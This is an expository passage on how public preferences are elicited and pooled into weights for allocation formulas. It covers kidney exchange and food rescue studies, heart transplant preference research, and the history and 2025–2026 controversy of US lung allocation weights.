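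Analysts usually pool several people's answers by taking the geometric mean of each comparison. If one person says urgency is 3 times as important as survival and another says it is a third as important, the geometric mean is 1 and the two attributes count equally. The ordinary average of 3 and 1/3 is 1.67, which would favor whichever attribute the analyst listed first.

Pooling can change who gets the organ. Suppose a second respondent gives the same answers as the first, but with survival and urgency swapped, giving him weights of 0.23 for urgency, 0.65 for survival and 0.12 for distance. The pooled weights are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Patient A scores 0.9 for urgency, 0.3 for survival and 0.2 for distance, and Patient B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. Nearer patients score higher on distance. A leads by 0.68 to 0.59 with the first respondent's weights, but B leads by 0.67 to 0.54 with the pooled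 weights.

### Working backward from choices

The main alternative is to show people whole cases or outcomes and infer the weights from their choices, so that they never have to name a number. In the hypothetical housing office, a serious defect counted 1 and a household reached before a hospital admission counted *a*. A tenant who would send the inspectors to the newer buildings must have an *a* above 2. If she also prefers 60 defects and 10 households to 40 defects and 15 households, her *a* is below 4. A choice between 45 defects with 10 households and 30 defects with 15 households would then show whether it is above or below 3.

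These answers describe her utility function, a formula that gives a higher score to the options she prefers. Most researchers assume that the function is linear, so it multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. A linear function can't represent some ordinary opinions, such as caring about distance only beyond 500 miles, unless the designers build them into the attributes.

People contradict themselves and each other, so researchers often fit a statistical model to their choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, every option has a score, and the chance that someone picks it over another option is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patients. Out of 100 people, 63 choose patient A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over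 C. If A's score is set to 1, the best fit gives B 0.57 and C 0.40. With these scores, the model predicts 64, 71 and 59 percent for the three comparisons, close to the actual choices.

### Early experiments with kidneys and food, 2016 to 2019

Two early projects built people's choices into an algorithm. They show how the methods began rather than what any agency does today.

Freedman and colleagues studied kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 people recruited online which attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. The attributes people most often said it ought to consider were age (80 responses), health behavior such as diet and drug use (53), unrelated health problems (44), and having dependents (18). Another 289 people then compared eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs. The profiles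 varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day), and other major health problems (none or skin cancer in remission). The young, healthy, light drinker won 94 percent of comparisons, and the profile with the opposite traits won 6 percent.

The researchers' algorithm found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the resulting scores only to break ties among solutions of that size. In simulations of five years of matching, it matched about 62 percent of patients, the same as the standard algorithm, but it matched patients with the most favored profile nearly twice as often as those with the least favored. Almost all the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

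Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores, which ran from 1 down to 0.003, with nearly equal ones from 1 down to 0.993 that kept the profiles in the same order. The matches barely changed, so the order of the profiles mattered much more than the exact weights. Exact weights are therefore less of a concern in tie-breaking, where a patient with a slightly higher score usually wins just as surely as one with a much higher score. They matter more in a composite score like the one in the AHP example, because changing the weights there changes the order of the patients. The researchers called the project a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

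Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations such as food pantries. Staff allocated each donation by hand, often to whoever was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organizations. Over a year, participants chose between two possible recipients at a time, which differed in eight respects, including travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A program learned a linear utility function for each person from 40 to 50 choices, and many people later made 50 to 100 more. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished, 10 picked the learned model to represent them and 5 picked their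 own rule.

Each person's model then voted on every donation under the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. With three pantries, first place earns 2 points, second 1 and third 0. If one voter ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points, A has 2 and C has 1. The participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the voting weight, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

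The researchers simulated the combined algorithm's decisions on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organizations that received least would have got about 20 percent of the food, up from about 5 percent under the staff's decisions. The median poverty rate in the neighborhoods served would have risen from 18.3 to 21.6 percent, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. According to *WeBuildAI*, participants also came to trust both the algorithm and the charity more. The simulation compared the algorithm with overworked dispatchers who tended to remember the same few recipients, so a formula that an engineer wrote alone might also have spread the food more evenly.

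The people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explained that staff of the recipient organizations spoke for these clients because the clients usually did not know where the food came from and the charity had no contact details for them. The clients could still have said whether a pantry's size or its neighborhood's poverty rate was a good guide to need. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the Borda vote to govern AI systems that combine models from many contributors, although the researchers assembled and ran their own test systems centrally.

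### Six outcomes for heart transplants

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Medical University of South Carolina have since moved from comparing patients to comparing the results of whole policies. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues showed participants two sets of national results for heart allocation. In one example, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from poor communities. Participants picked A, B or "too close to call."

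Each answer ruled out the weights that would have led to the opposite choice, and a program picked the next question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. After up to 30 questions, it switched to a slower procedure that is proven to reach the right weights if the person answers consistently. In tests with simulated respondents, choosing questions at random failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 questions.

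The researchers invited members of academic communities to take part. 26 people finished, and another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average. The people who finished needed about 40 questions each (the range was 17 to 74), then answered 10 more as a test. The weights learned from their answers correctly predicted 76 percent of the test answers, or 80 percent when "too close to call" answers were excluded. The researchers also gave large language models the participants' answers and written explanations, but none predicted better than the linear formula.

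The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy on records from January to March 2019 to maximize the resulting objective. They then simulated the following nine months to compare this policy with the current US rules and with a simple policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current rules | Life years only | Policy from the weights |
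|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
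| Miles traveled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score relative to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The last row shows each policy's total score across all six outcomes, using the participants' weights, divided by the score of an allocation made with full knowledge of every future donor and patient. The new policy beat the current rules on everything except distance. But the policy that considered only life years already reached 0.92, so most of the improvement did not depend on the survey's finer details. The survey's effect appears in the two rows on disadvantaged patients, where the new policy did 3 to 5 percentage points better than the life-years policy and lost little elsewhere.

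The 0.66 measures the current rules against a formula they were not designed to satisfy. That formula reflects the preferences of 26 people, 14 of whom had doctorates, and the published demographics do not show whether any of them had ever needed a heart transplant. The life years are predictions from statistical models of survival, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived under a different allocation.

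### Attributes without consequences

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026), an earlier position paper by some of the same researchers, argues that AHP can distort the values it is meant to measure. Respondents must compare two attributes as if all else were equal, but medical attributes tend to be correlated, so the comparison may describe patients who hardly exist. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 3 for three attributes to 45 for ten.

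Their deeper objection is that AHP has people judge means when they should be judging ends. A person may know that she wants fewer deaths on the waiting list but have no idea which weight on urgency would achieve that. The effect of a weight depends on the patients it applies to. Suppose every candidate for a heart scores between 0.45 and 0.55 for urgency, and between 0 and 1 for distance. With the AHP weights above, urgency can change a patient's total by at most 0.065, and distance by as much as 0.12. Distance would then have more influence on who gets the heart, even though the respondent called urgency five times as important.

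A defender of AHP can reply that the weights are only a first draft. An agency can run them through a simulation, show people the expected deaths and transplants, and ask them to revise their answers. This would deal with most of the objection if the agency does go back to the respondents. Asking about outcomes from the start is more direct, but it can miss convictions about how to treat a person, which do not show up in national totals. Someone may think that a patient who once donated a kidney has earned priority for an organ, whatever the effect on average survival. She could not express this through any of the six outcomes in the heart study.

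### How the question shapes the answer

People can give different answers to what looks like the same question. One manager at 412 Food Rescue thought about daily operations when she compared pairs of recipients, and the model learned from her choices weighted travel time heavily. When she wrote a scoring rule, she emphasized poverty and income instead. A volunteer found that she had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided on reflection that size should not matter. Other participants said choosing between pairs felt emotional and writing rules felt robotic. In the kidney survey, the instructions gave age as an example of an attribute, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge probably led more people to name it.

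If a person's priorities change with the format, an agency could get the weights it wants by choosing the questionnaire. The best protection is to ask in more than one way and show people where their answers conflict. Lee and colleagues did this by giving each participant both models without saying which was which, going through the cases where the two disagreed, and letting the participant choose. The manager kept the model that stressed travel time, which she thought mattered most in practice. The director of one recipient organization rejected his learned model, even though it predicted 90 percent of his choices and his own rule predicted only 76 percent. He believed that policy should follow principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case answers.

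His decision shows why predictive accuracy is an incomplete test, since a model can reproduce habits that a person would reject on reflection. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), a forerunner of the food project, reported roughly 90 percent accuracy for people who answered up to 100 questions. In the food project itself, the learned models averaged 83 percent accuracy on new questions, with a range of 56 to 94 percent. This kind of review took four or five sessions per person, and 8 of the 23 participants dropped out, so a national survey could offer it only to a sample.

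### Strategic answers

Respondents may also misstate their views to get a result that suits them. Anagnostides and colleagues note that small rural transplant centers gain when organs travel farther and urban centers lose, so staff at each have a reason to slant their answers about distance. Patients have a reason to overstate the importance of any attribute that would move them up the list. As a possible sign of this, the paper cites a survey on heart allocation that gave a weight of 13.9 percent to having been a living donor, which is unrelated to how urgently a patient needs a heart. The researchers concede that rewarding past donors could also bring in more donors, so the weight is weak evidence of strategic answering. The paper does not measure how often people answered dishonestly.

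Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible results, every voting rule that doesn't always follow one person's choice will, in some situation, give somebody a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose ten people using AHP all believe that urgency is 5 times as important as distance. If one of them says 9 instead, the pooled figure rises only to 5.3, but if five of them do, it rises to 6.7. One person who exaggerates therefore has little effect, but an organized group of hospitals could change the figure substantially.

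A median resists exaggeration better than an average. If five people want the weight on distance to be 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60, the average is 0.22 and the median is 0.15. The last person can raise the average to 0.30 by asking for 1.00, but the median stays at 0.15. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that people may rank the results in any order, whereas here each person prefers weights closer to her own. The protection weakens when there are several weights to set, because separate medians may not add up to 1, and rescaling them gives people a new way to influence the result. An agency could also compare the answers of hospital staff, patients and the general public to check whether each group's priorities match its interests.

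Anagnostides and colleagues want designers to make the method resistant to gaming from the start. They also present the objections that designers may not know every incentive and that people who do not understand or trust a rule may try to game it anyway. The later heart study, by several of the same researchers, used a plain average and left strategy-resistant rules to future work.

### Averages that represent nobody

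Even honest and careful answers can disagree, and an average hides this. In the heart study, the mean weight for hard-to-match patients was 0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.16, so some people must have cared about these patients far more than average and many hardly at all. Zilberstein and colleagues defend the mean because it maximizes total utility. That is a recognized ethical position, but it allows a majority to outvote a minority in every decision.

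At 412 Food Rescue, some participants favored large organizations and others favored small ones. In a simplified case where people care only about size, 60 percent might want large organizations first and 40 percent small ones first. If the first group gives size a weight of +1 and the second gives it −1, the average weight is +0.2. Because the average is positive, the larger organization ranks first in every comparison, and the 40 percent never get their way.

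Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a rule that avoids this. They treat each person's weights as an arrow pointing toward the features she favors. The group's arrow is the "angular mean," which minimizes the average squared angle to everyone's arrows. In the example, it lies 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 from the minority's. If the cases are spread evenly in every direction, the resulting ranking agrees with the majority on 60 percent of pairs and with the minority on 40 percent. The researchers prove that, under the same condition, every group gets at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run.

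Because the two sides in this extreme case want opposite things, the formula can reach an angle of 72 degrees only by putting most of its weight on something neither side cares about, such as travel time. Each side then wins its share of the comparisons more or less by accident. Baharav and colleagues also prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportional agreement within every batch of cases, although the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger.

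How much this matters depends on how much people disagree. The same researchers tested several rules on data from the food project, a kidney survey and a large survey about self-driving cars. In the full data, people's weights were so similar that the ordinary and angular means were less than 2 degrees apart. The gap widened only when the researchers kept just the two features people disagreed about most. In that version of the kidney data, the ordinary mean gave the worst-served person 0.3 times her proportional share of agreement, compared with 3.3 times under the angular mean. An agency can run the same test before it averages people's weights. But a reassuring result covers only the people in the data, and the food project's data include no clients.

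Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, keep the ranking of two options independent of a third, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Borda rule violates the independence condition. In the example with three pantries, B beat A by 3 points to 2. If pantry C closes for the day, A and B tie at one point each, although neither voter has changed how she ranks them.

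Averaging weights avoids Arrow's theorem because weights record how strongly people feel as well as the order of their preferences. This requires assuming that a weight of 0.3 means the same thing for everyone, which nobody can verify. In practice, the theorem is a reason to try several rules and see whether they rank cases differently. When they do, officials can show the disagreement instead of hiding it. The food project's screen showed dispatchers how each group had ranked every recommended recipient. One volunteer trusted the charity somewhat less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, but she was glad that dispatchers would at least see when her group disagreed with them.

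Participants can also vote on the weights directly. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a participatory budgeting method in which residents decide online how much of the budget should follow their individual votes rather than shared goals, and then how much weight each goal gets. The organizers still have to decide how to count that vote.

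## Choosing the weights in US organ allocation

When someone in the United States dies and leaves organs for transplant, a computer ranks the eligible patients for each organ. The ranking is public policy, even though private hospitals do the surgery. Congress created the national system in the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, and a federal regulation, the Final Rule, sets out what an allocation policy must achieve. At the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), committees that include doctors and patients draft the policies that set the formulas, and a board votes on them. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the federal health department, hires the contractors that run the network, and only HRSA can direct these contractors, according to OPTN (2026). One of them, the United Network for Organ Sharing, helps run the matching system under a contract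 that HRSA awarded in December 2025, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

OPTN has put its formulas to the public several times, first for kidneys.

### Life years or waiting time for kidneys

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) recounts the history of the kidney allocation formula. In the early 2000s, a patient's place in line for a kidney depended mostly on how long she had waited. Doctors could see that this wasted kidneys. One that might work for decades could go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient could get one that soon failed and have to rejoin the list.

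In 2007 the planners presented an alternative called life years from transplant. They would estimate how long a patient could expect to live with a new kidney, subtract her expected survival on dialysis, and give priority to the patients with the most to gain. A year on dialysis counted as less than a full year because life on dialysis is harder. If the ranking used life years alone, a 30-year-old who would gain 15 years would come before a 62-year-old who would gain 5 for every kidney, no matter how long the older patient had waited. Later drafts reduced this effect by also counting time on dialysis.

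People objected that the formula would move older patients down the list because of their age. The planners replied that it measured benefit, and that age mattered only because it predicted benefit. This was statistically accurate, but it would not have consoled a 62-year-old whose six years on dialysis would count for little. In 2011 the planners proposed matching the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest with the patients expected to live longest, and offering the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. This proposal met the same objection and also ran into federal law against age discrimination.

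OPTN's board approved a compromise in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. The fifth of kidneys expected to last longest go first to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival after a transplant, estimated from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. Waiting time decides who gets most of the other kidneys, and it is counted from the start of dialysis, even if a hospital adds the patient to the waiting list years later. Children, former living donors and patients who are very hard to match have separate priorities. The table compares two patients who have no such priority and no other illness.

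| Rule | 30-year-old, waiting two years | 62-year-old, waiting six years |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time (before 2014) | Behind for most kidneys | Ahead for most kidneys |
| Life years gained, used alone | Ahead for every kidney | Behind for every kidney |
| 2011 plan | Ahead for the longest-lasting fifth, and for others from donors aged 15 to 45 | Ahead for others from donors aged 47 to 77 |
| Rule adopted in 2013 | Ahead for the longest-lasting fifth | Ahead for most of the others |

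The planners had set out to maximize life years, but the objections led them to adopt a rule that considers expected survival for a fifth of the kidneys and mostly goes by waiting time for the rest. It is hard to say how much the objections persuaded the planners and how much the law forced the change, since a plan that broke age discrimination rules could not have gone ahead however few people complained. The process took about a decade. In the first year of the new rule, younger adults received a larger share of kidneys than before, and people over 65 received a smaller share.

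### 431 people and eight kinds of kidney patient

The 2014 rule still sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries. A patient whose hospital lay just outside a line on the map could fall behind everyone inside it. OPTN then set out to replace the classes for every organ with a single score that adds up points for each of a patient's characteristics. It calls this approach continuous distribution. Such a score needs weights, and OPTN asked people about them using the analytic hierarchy process.

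*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin 2022) reports that 431 people completed the kidney exercise online between January 27 and March 23, 2022. They compared eight kinds of patient two at a time, such as a child and a candidate who had once donated an organ. OPTN's staff had promoted the exercise at 11 regional and 10 committee meetings, so most of the people who heard about it worked in transplantation.

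| Group | Share of participants | Share of the result if each group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 16.7% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 16.7% |
| Patients | 10% | 16.7% |
| Staff of organ procurement organizations | 8% | 16.7% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory professionals | 6% | 16.7% |
| General public and others | 1% | 16.7% |

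Larkin calculated the weights once with every participant counted equally and once with every group counted equally, because the first method favored hospital staff. The second gave patients more influence, but one group had only about four members, so each of them counted roughly 65 times as much as a transplant hospital employee. Professionals made up four of the six groups, so they still had two-thirds of the influence. The patient group of about 43 people consisted mostly of organ recipients and their relatives, so few participants can have been waiting for a kidney at the time.

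Averaged across the groups, participants gave the highest priority to a medically urgent candidate, which for kidneys means someone who can no longer be connected to a dialysis machine, and the lowest to a candidate a short drive from the donor hospital. Here too, expected survival, which was central to the 2007 plan, ranked below other factors. Participants put a child, and a patient who was very hard to match, ahead of a patient likely to live a long time with a well-matched kidney.

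Larkin found that priorities varied between groups. People within a group also disagreed, and many comparisons came out as mild preferences or near ties. In the comments, one person wrote that a former living donor "wins every time," and another that nobody should come before a patient who will die without dialysis. A third distrusted urgency as a criterion because hospitals could game it.

Some participants objected to the questions. One pointed out that it made no sense to compare a child with a patient chosen for long expected survival, since a child would normally be expected to survive longer. Anagnostides and colleagues later made the same complaint about the method. Four days after the exercise opened, the staff changed the description of the nearby candidate, telling participants to assume that the other patient was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. People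 who had already answered had not been told this.

Larkin reminded the committees that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and that they should read the comments alongside the ratings. The warning was fair, since the participants were 431 volunteers and two-thirds of them came from one kind of workplace. It also left the kidney committee free to depart from the result. The committee had rated the attributes too, and it was to consider both sets of ratings and the law before choosing which weights to test in simulations. The designers used clinical data instead of asking participants where the data could put two attributes on one scale. For example, data could show how much blood type and antibodies each reduce a patient's chance of a match.

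Kidney allocation does not yet use a score based on any of this. In 2025 HRSA told OPTN to pause its work on continuous distribution because of problems with lung allocation, the only system already using it. The pause also applied to livers, for which OPTN had run a separate exercise in 2023.

### How the lung score works

OPTN had used the same method to consult people about lungs before it consulted them about kidneys. For lungs, it also let people see what the weights would do, which the kidney questionnaire didn't. Slides in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describe a public online tool in which anyone could change the weights, see how the order of patients changed, and compare two candidates by entering their medical details. The tool didn't forecast deaths or transplants, so it only partly answered the objection that people can't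 judge a weight without knowing its consequences. According to the slides, the proposed score incorporated the community's feedback on priorities.

The score took effect on March 9, 2023, according to Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect* (2023). OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the revised ones that replaced them in 2026.

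| Component | Points, 2023 | Points, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival (how soon the patient may die without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes (expected survival over five years) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology (blood type, antibodies and height, equally) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access: under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Patient access: former living donor | 5 | 4.72 |
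| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor hospital) | 10 | 15 |

Because the policy assigns points, anyone can see which factors it treats as equal. For patients aged 12 and over, the 2023 score gave 5 points for each year a patient could expect to live during the five years after a transplant. A patient who had donated an organ also got 5 points, so the formula valued a past donation as much as an extra year of life. Being under 18 earned 20 points, the equivalent of four years. A committee that had to defend these trade-offs aloud might have chosen differently.

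Each component of the formula has a weight and a rating scale that turns medical data into points. The scale for post-transplant survival is a straight line, but the one for urgency is a steep curve. If *d* is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, the 2023 urgency score was 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24. A patient expected to live half the year got about 4 of the 25 points, and one expected to live a tenth of it got about 18. A straight line would have given them 12.5 and 22.5. Urgency and survival have the same weight, but urgency contributes little until a patient is close to death, which a survey about weights alone would miss.

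*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, describes the early results as good. Transplant rates rose and fewer patients died waiting, while survival shortly after transplant did not get worse. Short patients, women and some patients with many antibodies seem to have gained better access. These are before-and-after comparisons from a period when lung transplantation was changing in other ways, so the score may not have caused all of the improvement.

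Patients with blood type O did badly under the new score. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to nearly anyone. The older rules gave some priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, but the new score did not. Transplants for type O patients then fell more than the simulations had predicted. In September 2023, six months after the launch, OPTN corrected the scale so that a type O candidate received the full 5 points for blood type, compared with 2.24 for type B, 0.30 for type A and none for type AB. This reduced the gap between type O candidates and the others but did not eliminate it.

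### Organs offered out of order

The score produces a list called a match run, and the organ procurement organization (OPO), the local agency that recovers the organs, must offer each lung to patients in that order. Any hospital may decline, and each refusal takes time. Because a lung doesn't last long outside the body, staff sometimes skip down the list to a hospital they expect to accept, which is officially called allocation out of sequence. This can save a lung that would otherwise be wasted, but it can also pass over the patients the formula ranked first, who may never find out.

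In October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in out-of-sequence lung allocation that coincided with the introduction of the score. The score could plausibly have caused the rise, because it brings patients from many distant hospitals to the top of the list, which means more phone calls and flights, whereas the old rules started with patients near the donor. But the evidence was only a correlation. A transplant physician who commented anonymously on the policy noted that out-of-sequence allocation was a problem for all organs, that it tends to rise when members are learning new rules, and that new kinds of donation and preservation were spreading in the same years. Kidneys had no composite score, so the score cannot explain their out-of-sequence allocations.

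The lung committee was planning to do more for type O patients when the report arrived, but OPTN's board told the committee to deal with logistics first. The board reasoned that if staff often ignored the list, nobody could tell whether a change to it was working, and that out-of-sequence offers might already have made the results of the blood type correction harder to interpret.

### The vote of November 20, 2025

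The committee held an extra meeting on the day the board was due to vote. OPTN (2025) summarizes what the committee brought to the board. Because of the deadline, the committee had done only limited modeling. It had looked at higher weights for placement efficiency and three new scales for converting distance into points. It had checked deaths on the waiting list, distance traveled, the number of hospitals near the top of each list, and the effects on children, short patients and patients with type O blood.

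Deaths on the waiting list rose under every scale when the weight was above 15 percent. A weight of 15 percent with the second scale cut travel substantially and reduced the number of hospitals near the top. It avoided most of the harm to children and type O patients, but short patients remained at risk because they need small lungs, which may have to come from far away. The summary gives no death counts for any option, so readers can't tell how large or certain the predicted harm was.

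The committee also heard that out-of-sequence allocation was already falling for all organs and approaching its pre-score level for lungs, which weakened the case for acting. All the members were uncomfortable with changing the system at that point. They then voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that the 15 percent option was the most responsible one if the board insisted on acting immediately.

The board adopted it by 30 votes to 2. Patient groups have described this as overruling a unanimous committee. The board did overrule the committee on whether to act, but it followed the committee's advice on how. Board members discussed the urgency of the problem and doubted that the improvement would last once people stopped being watched. They also discussed what a change might mean for lifting the pause on the other organs, so kidney and liver policy may have influenced the lung vote. OPTN (2026)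 recorded in February that the board had acted in response to an HRSA directive on allocation inequities.

The board used an emergency procedure, which let it change the policy before asking the public. The change would expire 12 months after taking effect unless the board made it permanent, amended it or replaced it.

### What the new weights do to two patients

Suppose Patient A has 60 of the 90 points that do not depend on distance and 2 of the 10 for placement efficiency, while Patient B has 54 and 7. Under the 2023 weights, A leads 62 to 61. The 2026 weights multiply the non-distance score by 85/90 and the placement efficiency score by 15/10. A now has 56.7 + 3 = 59.7 and B has 51 + 10.5 = 61.5, so the lung goes to B.

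This calculation leaves out the new distance scale, which OPTN introduced at the same time. The scale matters more than the weight. The next table applies both formulas from the policy document to several distances. The middle column shows the results if OPTN had raised the weight but kept the old scale.

| Nautical miles from donor hospital | Old scale, 10 points | Old scale stretched to 15 points | New scale, 15 points |
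|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.26 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 11.86 | 8.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |
| 1,500 | 5.51 | 8.27 | 3.30 |

Up to 400 miles, the new scale is almost the same as the old one scaled up. Beyond that, it falls steeply. A patient 1,000 miles away used to get 1.25 fewer points for distance than one 400 miles away, and now gets 9 fewer. The higher weight alone would have increased the difference to only 1.9 points.

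In one example, Patient C has 60 non-distance points and is 1,000 miles away, while Patient D has 54 and is 400 miles away. At the old exchange rate between points and survival, C's 6-point advantage was equivalent to more than a year of expected survival. Under the old policy, C led by 67.2 to 62.4. Raising the weight on distance alone would have left C ahead by 67.4 to 63.7, but with the new distance scale as well, D leads by 63.8 to 60.4.

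OPTN's official public summary shows the weights before and after in two tables but describes the scale in one sentence, without numbers. People who read only the summary would learn that distance had gone from 10 to 15 percent of the score. They would have had to work through the formulas in the full proposal to find out that distance had become about seven times as important between 400 and 1,000 miles.

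### The objections

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to OPTN in February, complaining that the decision had gone ahead without clear public communication, patient engagement or guidance on implementation. The foundation later reported that OPTN had acknowledged the letter but not answered it, so the foundation resubmitted it through a formal channel. By then 17 patient organizations had signed the letter, according to William Simmons, a lung patient from California who repeated its main points in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

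The groups' argument about deaths and the board's argument about travel rest on the same hurried modeling. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the committee's doctors and elected transplant recipients feared that more people with urgent needs would die on the waiting list. The model linked higher efficiency weights to more deaths, but the clearest warning was about weights above 15 percent, and the board went no higher. The groups have a stronger argument about procedure. OPTN normally models a policy at length and hears from the public before adopting it, but this time it planned to look for harm afterward. Under its monitoring plan, staff send the committee selected figures every month and detailed reports every three months, covering deaths, transplants and distance for many kinds of patient. The plan is serious, but it can detect extra deaths only after they have happened.

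Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant program at Tampa General Hospital, were worried about older patients with scarring of the lungs, which can kill quickly and unpredictably. These patients already get fewer points for expected survival after transplant, and now they would also lose points on lungs from far away. The two doctors added that hospitals that don't want to fly long distances can already filter out such offers, so they saw no need to penalize the hospitals that do.

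Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, went through the formula. OPTN had given type O patients more points in 2023 to correct a mistake, and in 2026 it took some of them back to solve a different problem, without modeling the combined effect of the changes. The reduction in blood type points is small, from 5 to 4.72. The effect of distance on a type O patient could be larger, depending on where suitable donors are. Sinha wanted the board to restore the old weights. Failing that, he proposed taking all 5 points from the priority for children, cutting it from 20 to 15, so that nobody would lose points for urgency or biology. Parents of young patients might be appalled, but a consultation on weights ought to bring out choices like this. The board had avoided saying which patients should lose priority by reducing everything else in proportion.

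The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) also told OPTN that it strongly opposed the change. It accepted that out-of-sequence allocation was a problem but found too little evidence to support either the policy or the way the board had adopted it. The OPOs, whose staff make the offers, have a different stake. One OPO, LifeLink of Florida, wrote in its comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026) that out-of-sequence allocation deserved thoughtful attention and that the system's integrity depended on everyone in it.

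Many critics thought OPTN should have enforced the existing list instead of rewriting it, and the government has since moved in that direction. HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026) announced plans for a regulation that would let the health secretary directly enforce certain OPTN policies for the first time. If HRSA had held that power in 2025, it would have had another way to respond to staff who skipped patients, besides the board's remedy of moving the formula closer to what the staff found practical.

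### Comments on a rule already in force

The new weights took effect on May 7, 2026, 168 days after the board voted for them as an emergency change. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) told hospitals that every lung candidate's score had changed. Public comments opened on May 20, six months after the vote, and closed on July 3, as OPTN (2026) reported. OPTN could have completed this 44-day consultation before the weights took effect. The contractor was still working on the necessary software changes in February, but that work did not prevent OPTN from asking for comments.

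Commenters also lacked some of the evidence. At a meeting on June 5, a board member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, which would help people judge the lung change. HRSA's data lead replied that the work was under way but technically complex. Another member had noticed that no new comments had appeared on the website since May 22. People could still submit comments, but for about two weeks they could not read the latest ones from others. According to OPTN (2026), the cause was a fault in how the site split comments into pages, which an HRSA official had contractors fix.

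OPTN presented the kidney exercise at regional meetings in 2022. In 2026, two online town halls replaced the spring and summer regional meetings. More than 1,500 people registered, and they sent in more questions than the hosts could answer live.

The Lung Transplant Foundation and the transplant society together offered supporters a letter template that took a minute to send, aiming for more than 500 submissions. The number of such letters is better evidence of how well the groups organized than of how many people had weighed distance against urgency for themselves. The more detailed comments, from Tampa and Sinha, gave the board arguments it could test.

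HRSA's stated purpose remained efficient placement and better compliance. HRSA said in its *June 2026 update* (2026) that feedback would "help shape potential updates" to lung policy. The board's August agenda, published by OPTN (2026), had no item on the lung weights, although it included a separate policy defining what counts as an organ offer, part of the effort against out-of-sequence allocation. In its *August 2026 update* (2026), HRSA reported no decision on lungs and announced a board meeting for September 28 and 29. The news page of OPTN (2026) still listed no decision on lungs in late November. Unless the board has acted without announcing it there, the emergency weights are still being used to rank patients and will lapse in May 2027 if the board does nothing.

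## Objectives the public was asked about and then rejected: Boston's school timetable and England's 2020 exam grades

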